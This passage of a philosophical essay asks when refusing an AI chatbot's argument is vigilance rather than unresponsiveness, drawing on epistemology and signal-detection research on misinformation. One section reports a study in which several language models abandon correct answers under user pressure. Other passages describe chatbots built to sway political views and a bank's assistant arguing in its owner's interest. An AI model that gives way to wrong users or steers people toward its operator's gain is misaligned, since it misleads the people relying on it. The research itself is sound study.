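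Alexander defends this as correct reasoning about probability. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones do, then his being convinced by an argument is no evidence for its conclusion. He still trusts his own reasoning about most things, and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

Fantl develops a similar idea in more detail. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" to someone who has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and cannot say what is wrong with it. On his definition, a person who is open-minded towards an argument must be willing to become less confident of her own view if she finds the argument apparently flawless. He thinks people can sometimes refuse to become less confident and still know that they are right.

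Everyone accepts that some arguments can be rejected without finding the flaw. Few people can explain what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, or with a clever proof that 1 = 0, but they still believe that things move and that 1 is not 0. Fantl extends the point to controversial matters, such as whether vaccines cause autism. He draws on the philosopher Tom Kelly's suggestion that we ask what best explains our failure to find a flaw. The argument may have no flaw, or it may have one that we lack the skill to find. The second explanation is more modest, and it is often better when the argument uses methods we have never learned to judge.

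Fantl explains this with Bayes' rule. How much a person's confidence should fall depends on how likely they would be to find the argument flawless if it were misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marta and an experienced restaurateur are each 90% sure that Dev's restaurant is a good investment, and that each would find a sound argument against it flawless 80% of the time. The restaurateur would find a misleading argument flawless only 10% of the time, but Marta would do so 70% of the time. If both find the assistant's argument flawless, the restaurateur's confidence should fall to 53% (0.09/0.17), while Marta's should fall only to 89% (0.63/0.71).

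A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out the surprising result that an amateur is often better placed than an expert to keep her belief. Ballantyne's *Let Me Think About It More* questions this result. Marta might reason that a restaurateur who could find no fault in the argument would become much less confident, so she should too. Fantl can reply that Marta has no reason to think a restaurateur would fail to find a fault. But she can easily ask one, and if she chooses not to, her ignorance is a weaker defence.

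A larger difficulty for Marta is the basis for her 90% confidence. Fantl's argument protects knowledge that people already have, and he requires them to be better at judging the evidence for their belief than the argument against it. Most people have very good evidence that vaccines don't cause autism. After knowing Dev for twenty years, Marta may have good evidence that he is honest and works hard, but the assistant never denied this. She can hardly know before a restaurant opens that it will survive. If she had started at 50%, the argument would have lowered her confidence only to 47%, but she would still have had no good reason to expect a profit. Dev's business plan is also a fluent argument about money, and she is no better at judging it than she is at judging the assistant's argument.

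### Does knowledge allow people to ignore evidence?

Suppose, though, that Marta does know the restaurant is a good investment. She might then reason that any evidence against it is misleading, because it is evidence against something true, and that she should disregard evidence she knows is misleading. That reasoning would let her disregard the assistant's argument, and anything else said against the restaurant, before hearing it.

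This is the dogmatism paradox, which grew out of a 1972 lecture by Saul Kripke and which Gilbert Harman published in 1973. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to stop listening to arguments against it.

Harman's solution is that "getting that further evidence can change what I know". Suppose you know that your car is in the car park, and then a reliable colleague tells you he saw one just like it being towed away. Before he spoke, you knew that any such report would be misleading. Now that you have heard it, you no longer know that your car is in the car park, so you no longer know that his report is misleading. In the same way, once Marta has heard the assistant's argument, she may no longer have the knowledge that would have entitled her to ignore it.

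Most philosophers have accepted this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways a dogmatist might get around it. Kripke noticed that a quick-thinking dogmatist could avoid the evidence. Marta might close the conversation before the assistant has finished, and ask her sister, who is an accountant, not to mention the restaurant. She would then never hear the evidence that could make her lose her knowledge.

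The statistician I. J. Good showed that this is usually unwise, because collecting evidence gives the best expected result when it takes almost no money or effort. By the assistant's figures, Marta's safest choice, the bond, is worth £44,000. If she could learn for certain, and for free, whether the restaurant would survive, she could invest if it would and buy the bond if it wouldn't, for an average of £54,400 (0.4 × £70,000 + 0.6 × £44,000). No real adviser can be certain, but an imperfect one may still be worth hearing. Bob Beddor has used Good's result to argue that it is irrational to plan to avoid evidence against one's beliefs.

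Harman's solution also barely addresses weak evidence. If you know a coin is fair, a short run of heads won't take that knowledge away, so you still know the run is misleading. Yet ignoring the run completely seems dogmatic. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that Harman's followers must therefore give up the very plausible principle that people are entitled to disregard evidence they know to be misleading.

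Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, accepts that principle but rejects an earlier step. He imagines Elena, who knows she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also believes that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her the exam was off, it would be off. She therefore knows about the exam without believing that all evidence against it must be misleading. If Simpson is right, Marta could know that the restaurant was a good investment and still have no right to assume that every argument against it was wrong.

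Fantl thinks that Harman's solution applies mainly to surprising evidence. You don't expect to hear that someone has towed your car, but you do expect clever people to have arguments against any controversial view, so you learn little from hearing one of these arguments. The assistant's argument contains both kinds of evidence. Marta always knew that a good case could be made against investing in restaurants, so hearing it should not change her mind much. But if she had assumed that Dev's rent was normal and the assistant shows her from his lease that it is twice what his neighbours pay, she has learned something new about this restaurant.

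Ignoring evidence can also make a person more confident. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using charged droplets and left out some whose results were too far from the value he thought plausible, which made his measurement more precise. Rachel Fraser considers such reasoning circular, though others think good theory should help scientists recognise bad data. Marta would have a weaker defence than Millikan if she dismissed every warning about the restaurant and then noticed that all the remaining evidence favoured it.

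### Who is owed an answer

Marta's refusal also raises a question about autonomy, which is roughly the capacity to govern oneself. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, argues that an autonomous person holds herself answerable for her commitments, feeling that she owes a response when someone legitimately asks her to justify them. This takes more than skill in arguing. Jackson quotes an earlier passage in which Westlund describes someone who could answer appropriately but doesn't see that she owes an answer, or isn't moved by the thought.

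Westlund asks people to be humble enough to accept that they may turn out to be unable to defend some of their commitments. She does not require them to win the argument. Marta could meet this standard by saying, "I can't answer the argument and it worries me, but it came from a bank that wants to sell me a bond." A person who has an answer to everything can still fail it. Westlund describes a character, Bigsby, who is so confident in the arguments for his values that he cannot entertain the possibility that they are mistaken. She thinks he is in the grip of his values and is not governing himself.

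People can also fail by deferring too deeply to someone else. Westlund describes a person who hears every challenge to her commitments as though it were meant for another person. Marta would be like this if she answered every question about the restaurant with "Dev has worked it all out" and never felt that the question was for her. Dev could change her mind by telling her to drop the plan, but she would not be answering for her own decision.

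Westlund's requirement covers only legitimate requests, and only under certain conditions. She doesn't list these conditions, and she treats which requests are legitimate as open to argument. It seems clear that a stranger at a bus stop has little claim to know why Marta is spending her savings this way, while her husband, who would have to live on less, has a strong one.

The assistant is more like the stranger. Westlund treats a demand for justification as something one party makes of another, or of herself, and a chatbot is probably not a party in this sense. The bank behind it has no special claim on Marta's reasons either, so she can close the conversation without answering. But if her husband asks about the rent tomorrow, she will still have to answer him, even though the issue first came up with a chatbot.

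Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, argues that we should ask a person for her reasons before deciding that she isn't autonomous, because not asking is disrespectful and we may be wrong about what her reasons are. This applies to anyone who sees Marta refuse and suspects that Dev has manipulated her. Lee also warns that answerability can put too much weight on being articulate. Marta may have good grounds for trusting Dev, having seen him cope with many bad nights in other people's kitchens, but be unable to turn them into an argument. If we judged her by how well she replied to the assistant, we would mostly be measuring how much better the assistant is with words.

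### A reason that could protect any belief

Marta's higher-order reasons are suspiciously easy to find. Every AI assistant is run by a company that wants something from its users, and nearly everyone has believed a bad argument at some point. If facts like these justify her refusal, they also justify anyone in refusing any argument from any AI. Someone who had simply made up her mind could always cite them, and it would be hard to say what she was doing wrong.

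Fantl faces the same problem with what he calls the "here-we-go-again" induction, the inference that if arguments of a certain kind have seemed flawless before but turned out to be misleading, we shouldn't take the next one too seriously. He is convinced when Josephine Ross points out that opponents of same-sex marriage appealed to the good of children, just as opponents of interracial marriage once had. But he isn't convinced when opponents of abortion compare the arguments for it to the old arguments for slavery. He hopes that some restricted form of the induction is sound, and worries that without restrictions it would undermine much of what we want to claim to know.

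Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, show how someone could cut herself off from the truth in this way while updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose that Marta hears about the restaurant only from Dev, and begins 60% sure that he is reliable. Every week he sends her a cheerful report. She thinks the chance of getting such a report is 80% if he is reliable and 20% if he is not. After one report she should be 86% sure that he is reliable, after two 96%, and after three 99%. As her trust in Dev grows, she gives less and less weight to anything that conflicts with his reports, and even to things he leaves out. In the model, this can happen even if the later reports only repeat the earlier ones.

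Marta's mistake is in the 20%. An over-optimistic friend would send cheerful reports too, and a repeated report is hardly new evidence, so the reports should not make her so sure of Dev. But she would probably need information from someone else to discover this, and she now trusts him too much to look for it.

Her position is worse if Dev can also answer his critics. Asher and Hunter call a body of testimony "argumentatively complete" if the people giving it can answer every doubt, including doubts about their own credibility. Dev might tell Marta that banks always talk down small businesses, that accountants like her sister don't understand food, and that the restaurateur across the road is afraid of competition. Each is a higher-order reason, and any of them could be true.

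Asher and Hunter model this as a game between a learner who has relied on such a source and an investigator who tries to make him take another source seriously. The learner accepts a proposal about whom to trust only if he has no argument against it. Since his source always supplies another argument, the investigator has no winning strategy. If she proposes standards for judging sources, or standards for judging those standards, the source will attack them too. Asher and Hunter conclude that no purely epistemic argument can free him. They add that people sometimes escape for other reasons, such as no longer enjoying being part of the group that shares the belief.

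A chatbot may fit this description even better than Dev does, because it has ready answers. If Marta talked only to the assistant and believed whatever she could not rebut, she could become as blind to its mistakes as she might otherwise be to Dev's. The objection therefore counts against unlimited deference to an AI as much as against unlimited distrust.

The proof also depends on the learner letting a source's attacks on its rivals reduce their credibility to nothing. Asher and Hunter show that the blindness does not arise if he discounts those attacks. Marta can let Dev's remark about accountants lower her trust in her sister a little, but she should not let it settle the matter, since Dev's own reliability is part of what she is trying to judge.

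### When the distrust is legitimate

The answer to the objection is that being able to think of a higher-order reason isn't enough. Marta's distrust must first have a ground, meaning a fact that makes it more likely that she would have met such a good argument even if its conclusion were false. The bank's interest is a ground if its assistant would argue for the bond whatever the restaurant was like. The fact that a machine produced the argument isn't enough. Her record is a ground only if she counts the successes along with the failures. If she has acted on thirty arguments that she found flawless and two misled her, such arguments have been right 93% of the time, and her record is a reason to trust this one.

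The reason for refusing the argument must also be independent of the view that the refusal protects. If Marta has only Dev's word that the assistant is biased, she should check, for example by looking up who runs it and what it has advised other people to do.

She should also limit her distrust to what her reason for it affects. The bank's interest casts doubt on the estimate of 60%, but not on the multiplication or the rent, which she can check herself. Her bad record with financial arguments is no reason to ignore what the same assistant tells her about food hygiene. Alexander similarly limits his policy to a few treacherous subjects and still trusts his judgment on others.

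Finally, the distrust must yield to evidence that the argument or its source is reliable. Marta might take the figures to an accountant who charges the same fee whatever she decides. If he also puts the chance of failure at about 60%, the bank's interest is no longer a good reason to doubt that number. A consumer group might find that the bank's assistant regularly recommends other companies' products when they are better, which would weaken her reason for distrusting the assistant in the first place. If no such evidence could reduce her distrust, it is no longer a response to the bank's interest. She can guard against this by deciding, before she sees the accountant, what he would have to say to change her mind.

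She could also find a reason to distrust the accountant, but that doubt has to meet the same conditions. If she knows that accountants tend to be cautious, she may reasonably think that the true figure is 50% instead of 60%, but not that his opinion is worthless. Asher and Hunter's learner goes wrong because he lets each new doubt discredit a source completely, and because all his doubts have the same origin.

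Someone who meets these conditions can still be wrong, since even a biased bank sometimes gives good advice. Because Marta distrusts the assistant, she also does not know how likely she is to lose her money, which gives her some reason to risk less of it. She might do better to offer Dev £10,000 than to treat her doubts as permission to hand over all £40,000.

### Rejecting the weighing and not the facts

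Most of the assistant's argument concerns facts, but its last step is a value judgment that helping a friend isn't worth an expected loss of £12,000. Marta could accept every figure, including the 60%, and still reject this step because she cares more about Dev's restaurant than the assistant assumed and is willing to accept that expected loss to give her friend a chance. She would then need no higher-order reason, because she would not be distrusting any factual claim.

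The assistant's accuracy about restaurants gives it no authority over this decision. An independent accountant could confirm every number without showing that Marta values friendship too highly. If the assistant keeps repeating the same figures, it gives her no new reason to change her mind, because she has already accepted them.

Reasons can still bear on how she weighs things. She might not have thought about how she would live at seventy without the money, or about how guilty Dev would feel if he lost it. She should be able to recognise these considerations, and her husband could fairly ask her about them. She may also be wrong about facts about herself. If she says that she wouldn't mind losing the money, she is predicting how she will feel, and people who know her well may predict that better than she can.

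She also has to keep her values from affecting her view of the facts. Her wish to help Dev is a reason to invest, but it is not evidence that the restaurant will survive. If she had said, "It will probably fail and I want to do it anyway," she would have answered the assistant's argument. But if her affection for Dev makes her believe the chance of failure is 20%, she has disputed a factual premise without evidence.

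An assistant can make the two harder to separate by how it presents the choice. The same £12,000 sounds like a mistake if the assistant calls it a loss, and like generosity if it calls it the price of helping Dev to open. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) worries that people who lack help may be overwhelmed by complicated choices, but that if AI systems constantly frame those choices for them, their priorities may gradually stop being their own. He calls this a kind of "autocomplete for life" and proposes that AI systems instead ask Socratic questions, so that users form their own judgments.

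Questions can also steer people, for example "Do you really want to gamble with your old age?" But an assistant that followed Koralus's proposal could give Marta its estimate of the odds, explain the basis for that estimate, and ask how much she was willing to lose for Dev's sake. If she said £12,000 or more, the assistant would have no argument left against her decision, though it could still ask whether she could afford to lose £40,000 if the restaurant closed.

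## Telling vigilance from unresponsiveness

Someone who watched Marta turn down the assistant's argument could not tell whether she was responding to the bank's interest or had simply made up her mind. Experimenters have an advantage because they can change one thing at a time and see whether people respond.

| Experiments | What the researchers varied | What people tracked | What people missed |
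|---|---|---|---|
| Paid recommendations (Oktar and colleagues) | The adviser's payment, how much she cared, and whether the listener gained too | All three | Unknown, since nobody established the right discount |
| Urn game (Farina and colleagues) | How many balls the sender could choose from | That more choice makes her evidence weaker | How much weaker |
| Logic problems (Trouche and colleagues) | Whether the argument led to the right answer | Mostly, whether the argument worked | Flaws in a third of their own bad arguments |
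| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Which side the chatbot argued, and whether it had to be truthful | How strong the evidence seemed | Whether the evidence was true |
| Campaign chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | An AI label and a statement of the chatbot's purpose | The purpose | Unknown, since nearly all the claims were accurate |
| Bias warnings (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Warnings that the chatbot favoured the other party | The supposed bias | That the chatbot was right |

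People responded to motives when someone pointed them out, and to the quality of an argument when they could check it themselves. They did worst with factual claims they couldn't check. But none of these experiments varied both the motive and the soundness of the argument, so they don't show whether learning about a motive makes people better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones or just more likely to reject both.

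### What a rate of refusals leaves out

One refusal can't show whether someone is vigilant or unresponsive, though a longer record of their behaviour might seem to. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers and the replies that users sent next, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to let researchers use. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into three kinds. "Where does it say that?" would count as checking, "The notice says Monday" as challenging, and carrying on without either as accepting. Users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

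Whether that is a lot depends on how many of the answers were wrong, which nobody knows. If 5% were wrong, more than four in five of the checks and challenges must have concerned right answers. That would not show that users were too suspicious, because it is often sensible to ask for the source of a right answer. If 40% were wrong, users must have let more than a quarter of the wrong answers pass without comment. In either case, we still would not know whether users were more likely to question a wrong answer than a right one.

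We can't tell from the transcripts either. A user who writes "The notice says Monday" has challenged the chatbot even if the notice says something else. A user who looks up the answer in another window, finds that it is right and moves on appears to have accepted it without checking it. Biswas and Lin make both points. They also had one person review samples of the model's labels, and that person agreed with 89% of the labels for checking and 92% of those for challenging. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

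Users often had little to inspect on the spot. A software search flagged phrases invoking research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, though a small audit suggests that only about 21% of all answers were correctly flagged. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address. Someone who wanted to check a claim usually had to ask the chatbot about it or look elsewhere.

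Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged about 71% of the time or more. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. A programmer who kept finding real mistakes in the chatbot's code could produce one, and so could a programmer who kept rejecting code that worked.

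### Sensitivity and criterion

To tell these two programmers apart, we need to know how often each accepts sound answers and how often each accepts unsound ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, turns these two rates into two separate measurements. Suppose a listener finds each argument more or less convincing and accepts those that reach a certain threshold. If he has any skill, he will find sound arguments more convincing on average, but he will find some unsound ones more convincing than some sound ones.

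His sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between how convincing he finds the average sound argument and the average unsound one. His criterion, c, is how far his bar lies above the midpoint between those averages. Let H be the share of sound arguments he accepts and F the share of unsound ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For instance, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means he accepts sound and unsound arguments equally often. A positive c means he is generally reluctant to accept arguments, and a negative c means he is generally inclined to accept them.

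Imagine three users who each hear equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments from a chatbot.

| User | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | All arguments rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.52 |
| C | 50% | 5% | 72.5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

For C, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 and c is 1.64/2 = 0.82. An argument that C accepts has a 91% chance of being sound (50/55), while one that B accepts has a 50% chance. Someone who saw only their refusals would think B and C equally stubborn, because they reject almost the same share of arguments.

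A and C are almost equally good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, but C has a higher criterion for accepting them. Neither criterion is right in all circumstances. Suppose, as in the earlier example about messages, that a listener gains 1 by accepting a sound argument and loses 3 by accepting an unsound one. When half of the arguments are sound, C gains an average of 0.18 per argument and A only 0.10. When nine in ten are sound, A gains 0.66 and C only 0.44, because C rejects so many sound ones. A high criterion can therefore be reasonable when a source is often wrong or when mistakes do a lot of harm.

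B is harder to interpret. He may be ignoring what the chatbot tells him, or he may be trying hard to judge arguments on a subject he knows nothing about. His d′ of 0 means that he accepts unsound arguments as often as sound ones, and either explanation could produce this result.

### AI agents under pressure from users

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) made this kind of measurement in *Correction or Manipulation?*, which takes its idea of vigilance from Sperber and colleagues. They tested seven language models, each on questions that it consistently answered correctly and questions that it consistently answered incorrectly. A simulated user pressed the model to change its answer, and so was wrong about the first set and right about the second. The user's wording was the same for both sets, so a model that changed its answer more often when the user was right was discriminating, at least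 on those questions.

The rate at which models accepted corrections would be misleading on its own. When the user was right, five of the seven models changed their answer at least 79% of the time, but those five also gave up correct answers in more than half of the conversations where the user was wrong. The other two, both versions of GPT-6, gave up correct answers at most 25% of the time and had the highest sensitivity, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8.

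One of these, GPT-6 Luna Pro, behaved rather like user C in some conversations and user A in others. When the user simply disagreed, its d′ was 1.63 and its c was 1.08, which corresponds to giving way to about 40% of users who were right and 3% of those who were wrong. When the user kept repeating the same answer, d′ was 1.72 but c fell to −0.07, which corresponds to about 82% and 21%. Repetition made the model much more likely to give way, but hardly changed how well it distinguished users who were right from those who were wrong.

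Basta and colleagues also instructed three of the models to change an answer only if a second look or some checkable evidence supported the change. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 gave way to wrong users who claimed expertise 11% of the time instead of 97%, but it also gave way to right users only 38% of the time instead of 99%. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction raised the criterion without improving sensitivity. Llama was the only model whose discrimination improved, and part of that improvement may be an artefact, because a model that gives way almost every time leaves too little variation to measure d′ reliably. The same problem would arise with a person who rejected every argument, because we couldn't tell whether he had a d′ of 0 or was an excellent judge with a very high criterion.

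Researchers could reverse this design by having the AI argue and measuring whether people give way more often when it is right. In the original, the two sets used different questions, so one set may have been harder, and the textbooks that users cited were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. Researchers could improve on this by writing a sound and an unsound argument about the same question and choosing at random which one each person hears.

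They should also watch what people do afterwards. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-service agents that could change an account only after the system had verified the customer. GPT-6 Luna sometimes gave up correct answers under pressure, but it never changed an account without verification. People can also say one thing and do another. The man with the kitchen wall might tell a researcher that the chatbot had convinced him but still refuse to let a builder touch the wall. He would then have recognised the reason without reacting to it.

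### Judging people by what they know

A measure of sensitivity counts how often people are right, which depends partly on what they know. Kubsch proposes a different standard: a person's trust is calibrated if it fits her evidence. Her trust can therefore be calibrated when she accepts a false claim that nothing she knows gives her reason to doubt, but not when she accepts a true claim because it sounded confident.

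In one of Kubsch's examples, a student asks a chatbot why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The chatbot might answer correctly that some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound when it hits the floor. It might answer that each bounce uses up energy, which a student who knows that energy is conserved should reject. Or it might answer that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so some of its energy is lost. This last answer is also wrong, because the energy the ball loses to gravity on the way up returns on the way down. But it is harder to catch because it uses real terms from physics. A student who can't work out what is wrong with it could still notice that it doesn't fit with anything she knows, and ask a teacher before believing it.

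Kubsch's standard matters to anyone who wants to blame a person for a low d′. Suppose the man with the kitchen wall remembers seeing a steel beam resting on it, but doesn't know that the beam was only there during repairs. Because of this memory, he rejects an argument that every engineer would call sound. A test would record that he rejected a sound argument, although he responded properly to the evidence he had. Conversely, a man who rejects every argument about walls will correctly reject all the unsound ones without thinking about any of them.

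Kubsch suggests measuring vigilance by planting errors in a chatbot's answers while students work on a science project with it. Researchers would first find out what each student knows, then plant only errors she knows enough to catch. If she misses one, she did not use what she knew. They would not ask her to judge the answers, because a student who checks carefully when told to may not check at all when alone with a chatbot. The method depends on researchers being right about what each student knows, and students might guess that somebody was watching for errors. It also leaves out cases in which a student doesn't know enough to check an answer and ought to suspend judgment.

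People who recognise the limits of their knowledge may be better at using that knowledge. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 Polish students one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one made dubious claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one was nonsense about electromagnetic fields from muscles. The students also rated how far they agreed with statements about themselves, for example that their views on health might be wrong.

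Humbler students found the two bad conversations less credible (correlations of −.39 and −.46), but humility was almost unrelated to ratings of the accurate one (−.04). If humility just made people doubtful, it should have lowered all three ratings. But only 33 students read each conversation, and a direct comparison between the accurate conversation and the worst one was not statistically significant (p = .074). A stronger test that combined the two bad conversations found a difference, but Rządeczka and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Because there was only one conversation of each kind, something else about those conversations could also explain the result.

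### Training people to doubt

The difference between sensitivity and criterion has caused a long dispute about how to protect people from misinformation. A course that teaches people to reject more false news may have made them better judges or only more suspicious of all news. More suspicion could do harm, because people already lean towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments in which 194,438 people judged news stories. People rated true stories as considerably more accurate than false ones, but they were slightly better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true.

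The same review found that people were much more sceptical of stories that suited the other political side, but it found no clear sign that they were worse at telling which of those stories were true. Partisanship seems mainly to raise the criterion for accepting unwelcome news. Partisans who reject most of what the other side tells them may still be responding to differences in its quality.

Much of the dispute concerns inoculation, which teaches people common manipulation tricks before they meet them, often through a game or a short video. Stafford describes this dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An early reanalysis of only eight studies found that inoculation games made people more sceptical without making them more discerning. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) then reanalysed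 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both made people more discerning without making them more sceptical in general.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reports instead that inoculation and media-literacy training made people's criterion stricter without improving their discrimination. Until somebody explains why two such large analyses disagree, we can't assume that this kind of training improves judgment. The second analysis also found that paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination and left the criterion unchanged. This suggests that some people who seem unable to tell true from false could do it if they had a reason to make the effort, in which case a low d′ would not show that they lack the ability.

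The content of the training may matter. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught some participants about persuasion strategies that are common in false claims, such as appeals to fear or authority, and reminded them that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. In an earlier trial, they had used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to simulate American adults. Without the reminder, the simulated adults became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones. When the reminder was included, they distinguished true claims from false ones much better than they did with no briefing.

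The results with 749 real Americans were more modest. The full briefing did not significantly widen the average gap between their ratings of true and false claims. The gap grew by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for unfamiliar topics, but almost not at all for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was practically the same in every group, so the briefing did not make people cynical. Knowing the usual tricks may have helped most on unfamiliar topics because people had fewer beliefs to check those claims against.

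A brief lesson may work better than repeated ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that short tips on spotting AI-generated images improved people's judgment without making them distrust real photographs. It also mentions an earlier study in which repeated training led people to call more images fake.

Warnings about chatbots raise the same question. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot trying to change their views. Some first read that language models can be confident but wrong, and that people can instruct them to persuade or to present one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on people's views by about 48%. In the second experiment, some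 people were also told which position the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

The general warning is true of every chatbot, so it gives no information about which arguments are sound. It might still improve sensitivity by prompting people to look harder for flaws, or it might only raise their criterion. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning had a fairly specific effect. But somebody can go on trusting AI with recipes and code while rejecting all its claims about politics, true or false. Orchinik and Rand leave it to future research to find ways of making people more discerning and not just more sceptical.

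### Crossing soundness, source and motive

An experiment could separate vigilance from unresponsiveness by independently varying whether the argument is sound, whether it comes from a chatbot or a person, and whether the speaker gains if the listener accepts it.

Suppose the question is whether a new bus lane has shortened journeys in a town. The sound argument compares journey times in the same month before and after the lane opened, and adds that times on similar roads did not change. The unsound one compares a month when schools were open with a month of school holidays, and gives the dates so an attentive reader can find the flaw. Either argument could come from a chatbot or from a human analyst with the same record of accuracy. Participants would learn either that the speaker was independent or that the bus company was paying for the advice. Each person would judge many such arguments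 on different questions. Half of the sound arguments and half of the unsound ones would go against what the person already thought, so nobody could score well by accepting only conclusions they already agreed with.

A vigilant listener who could follow the arguments would accept sound ones more often than unsound ones, whoever made them. She would set a higher bar for the bus company's arguments, especially where she had to take a figure on trust. She would treat the chatbot and the analyst about the same, since their records are equally good. Someone with a blanket distrust of chatbots would separate good arguments from bad ones when they came from the analyst, but reject nearly everything from the chatbot. His results with the analyst would show that he could judge these arguments, so a lack of skill could not explain why he rejected the chatbot's. A person who had made up her mind about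 bus lanes would accept whatever agreed with her, regardless of the argument, the speaker or the payment.

Varying the speaker's motive also keeps people who know they are poor judges of arguments from being mistaken for unresponsive. Suppose two people, like user B, accept 30% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. The first accepts 30% from everybody. The second accepts 55% from independent speakers and 5% from paid ones, which also averages 30%. Both have an overall d′ of 0, but the second is responding to a higher-order reason. If he can't tell a good argument about traffic from a bad one, considering who is paying the speaker may be the best he can do.

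A further step would test whether participants' distrust responds to evidence, as legitimate distrust must. After participants had rejected the chatbot's arguments several times, researchers could tell them that an independent audit had found it right on 38 of 40 similar questions. A vigilant person should then need less convincing to accept what the chatbot says. They could also give participants who rejected everything stronger and stronger arguments, ending with a proof the participants could check themselves, to see whether anything would change their minds.

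The disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr covers only a small part of this design. Telling people the chatbot's purpose cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3, but the experiment had no human speaker, and nearly all of the chatbot's claims were accurate. Suppose it had included a second chatbot with unsound arguments, which also moved people by 13 points without the disclosure. The disclosure might then have cut the effect of both chatbots to 6.3, making people more resistant but no more discerning. Or it might have cut the effect of the sound arguments to 10 and of the unsound ones to 2.6, which also averages 6.3 but would mean that people had used the warning to find bad arguments. The published result is compatible with either outcome, and even with people becoming less discerning.

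Average changes in opinion alone would not distinguish between these possibilities. If sound arguments had moved people by 16 points and unsound ones by 10, halving both effects would shrink the gap from 6 points to 3, even if people could still tell the arguments apart equally well. Researchers would also need to ask people whether they accepted each argument to calculate d′ and c.

### Who decides what is sound

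Any such test requires somebody to decide which arguments are sound. This is easy for logic problems and possible for bus journeys, but people most want to protect themselves from arguments about matters such as taxes and immigration, where experts disagree. If a panel of economists decided which arguments about rent control were sound, a participant who rejected their view would get a low score, and so might one who knew something about her own city that the panel did not. Arguments made entirely of true but carefully selected facts are also hard to classify. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether rents in a city will rise this year. But a sound argument can lead to a wrong prediction, so they would still have to judge the argument separately.

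A criterion measured in the laboratory would also be a poor guide to the one the same person uses at home. Participants who notice that half of the arguments are unsound should become stricter than they would be with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. Researchers could vary the share of unsound arguments and see whether participants adjust their criterion, which would be a sign of vigilance.

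Reactance is another difficulty, because resentment at a chatbot's attempt to persuade could raise a person's criterion just as reasoning about its motives would. Few people in the disclosure experiment reported anger, but others may have been annoyed without noticing or admitting it. A better check, based on an idea from Oktar and colleagues, would include a speaker who tries to persuade the listener but gains only if the listener does too. People who reason about motives should trust this speaker more, while people who resent pressure should still resist.

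Fatigue is harder to avoid, because measuring one person's sensitivity takes many arguments. With 20 sound arguments and 20 unsound ones, chance could easily put user C's measured d′ between about 0.6 and 2.7, and user B's between −0.8 and 0.8. With 100 of each, the ranges narrow to about 1.2 to 2.1 and −0.4 to 0.4, but at two minutes per argument the test would take nearly seven hours. Measuring sensitivity separately for each source and motive with the same precision would take even longer. A tired participant who began to answer at random would look unresponsive. Researchers could get precise results sooner by combining many people's answers, but these would describe the group rather than an individual such as the man with the kitchen wall. They could also spread the arguments over several weeks, though participants would then have time to look up the answers.
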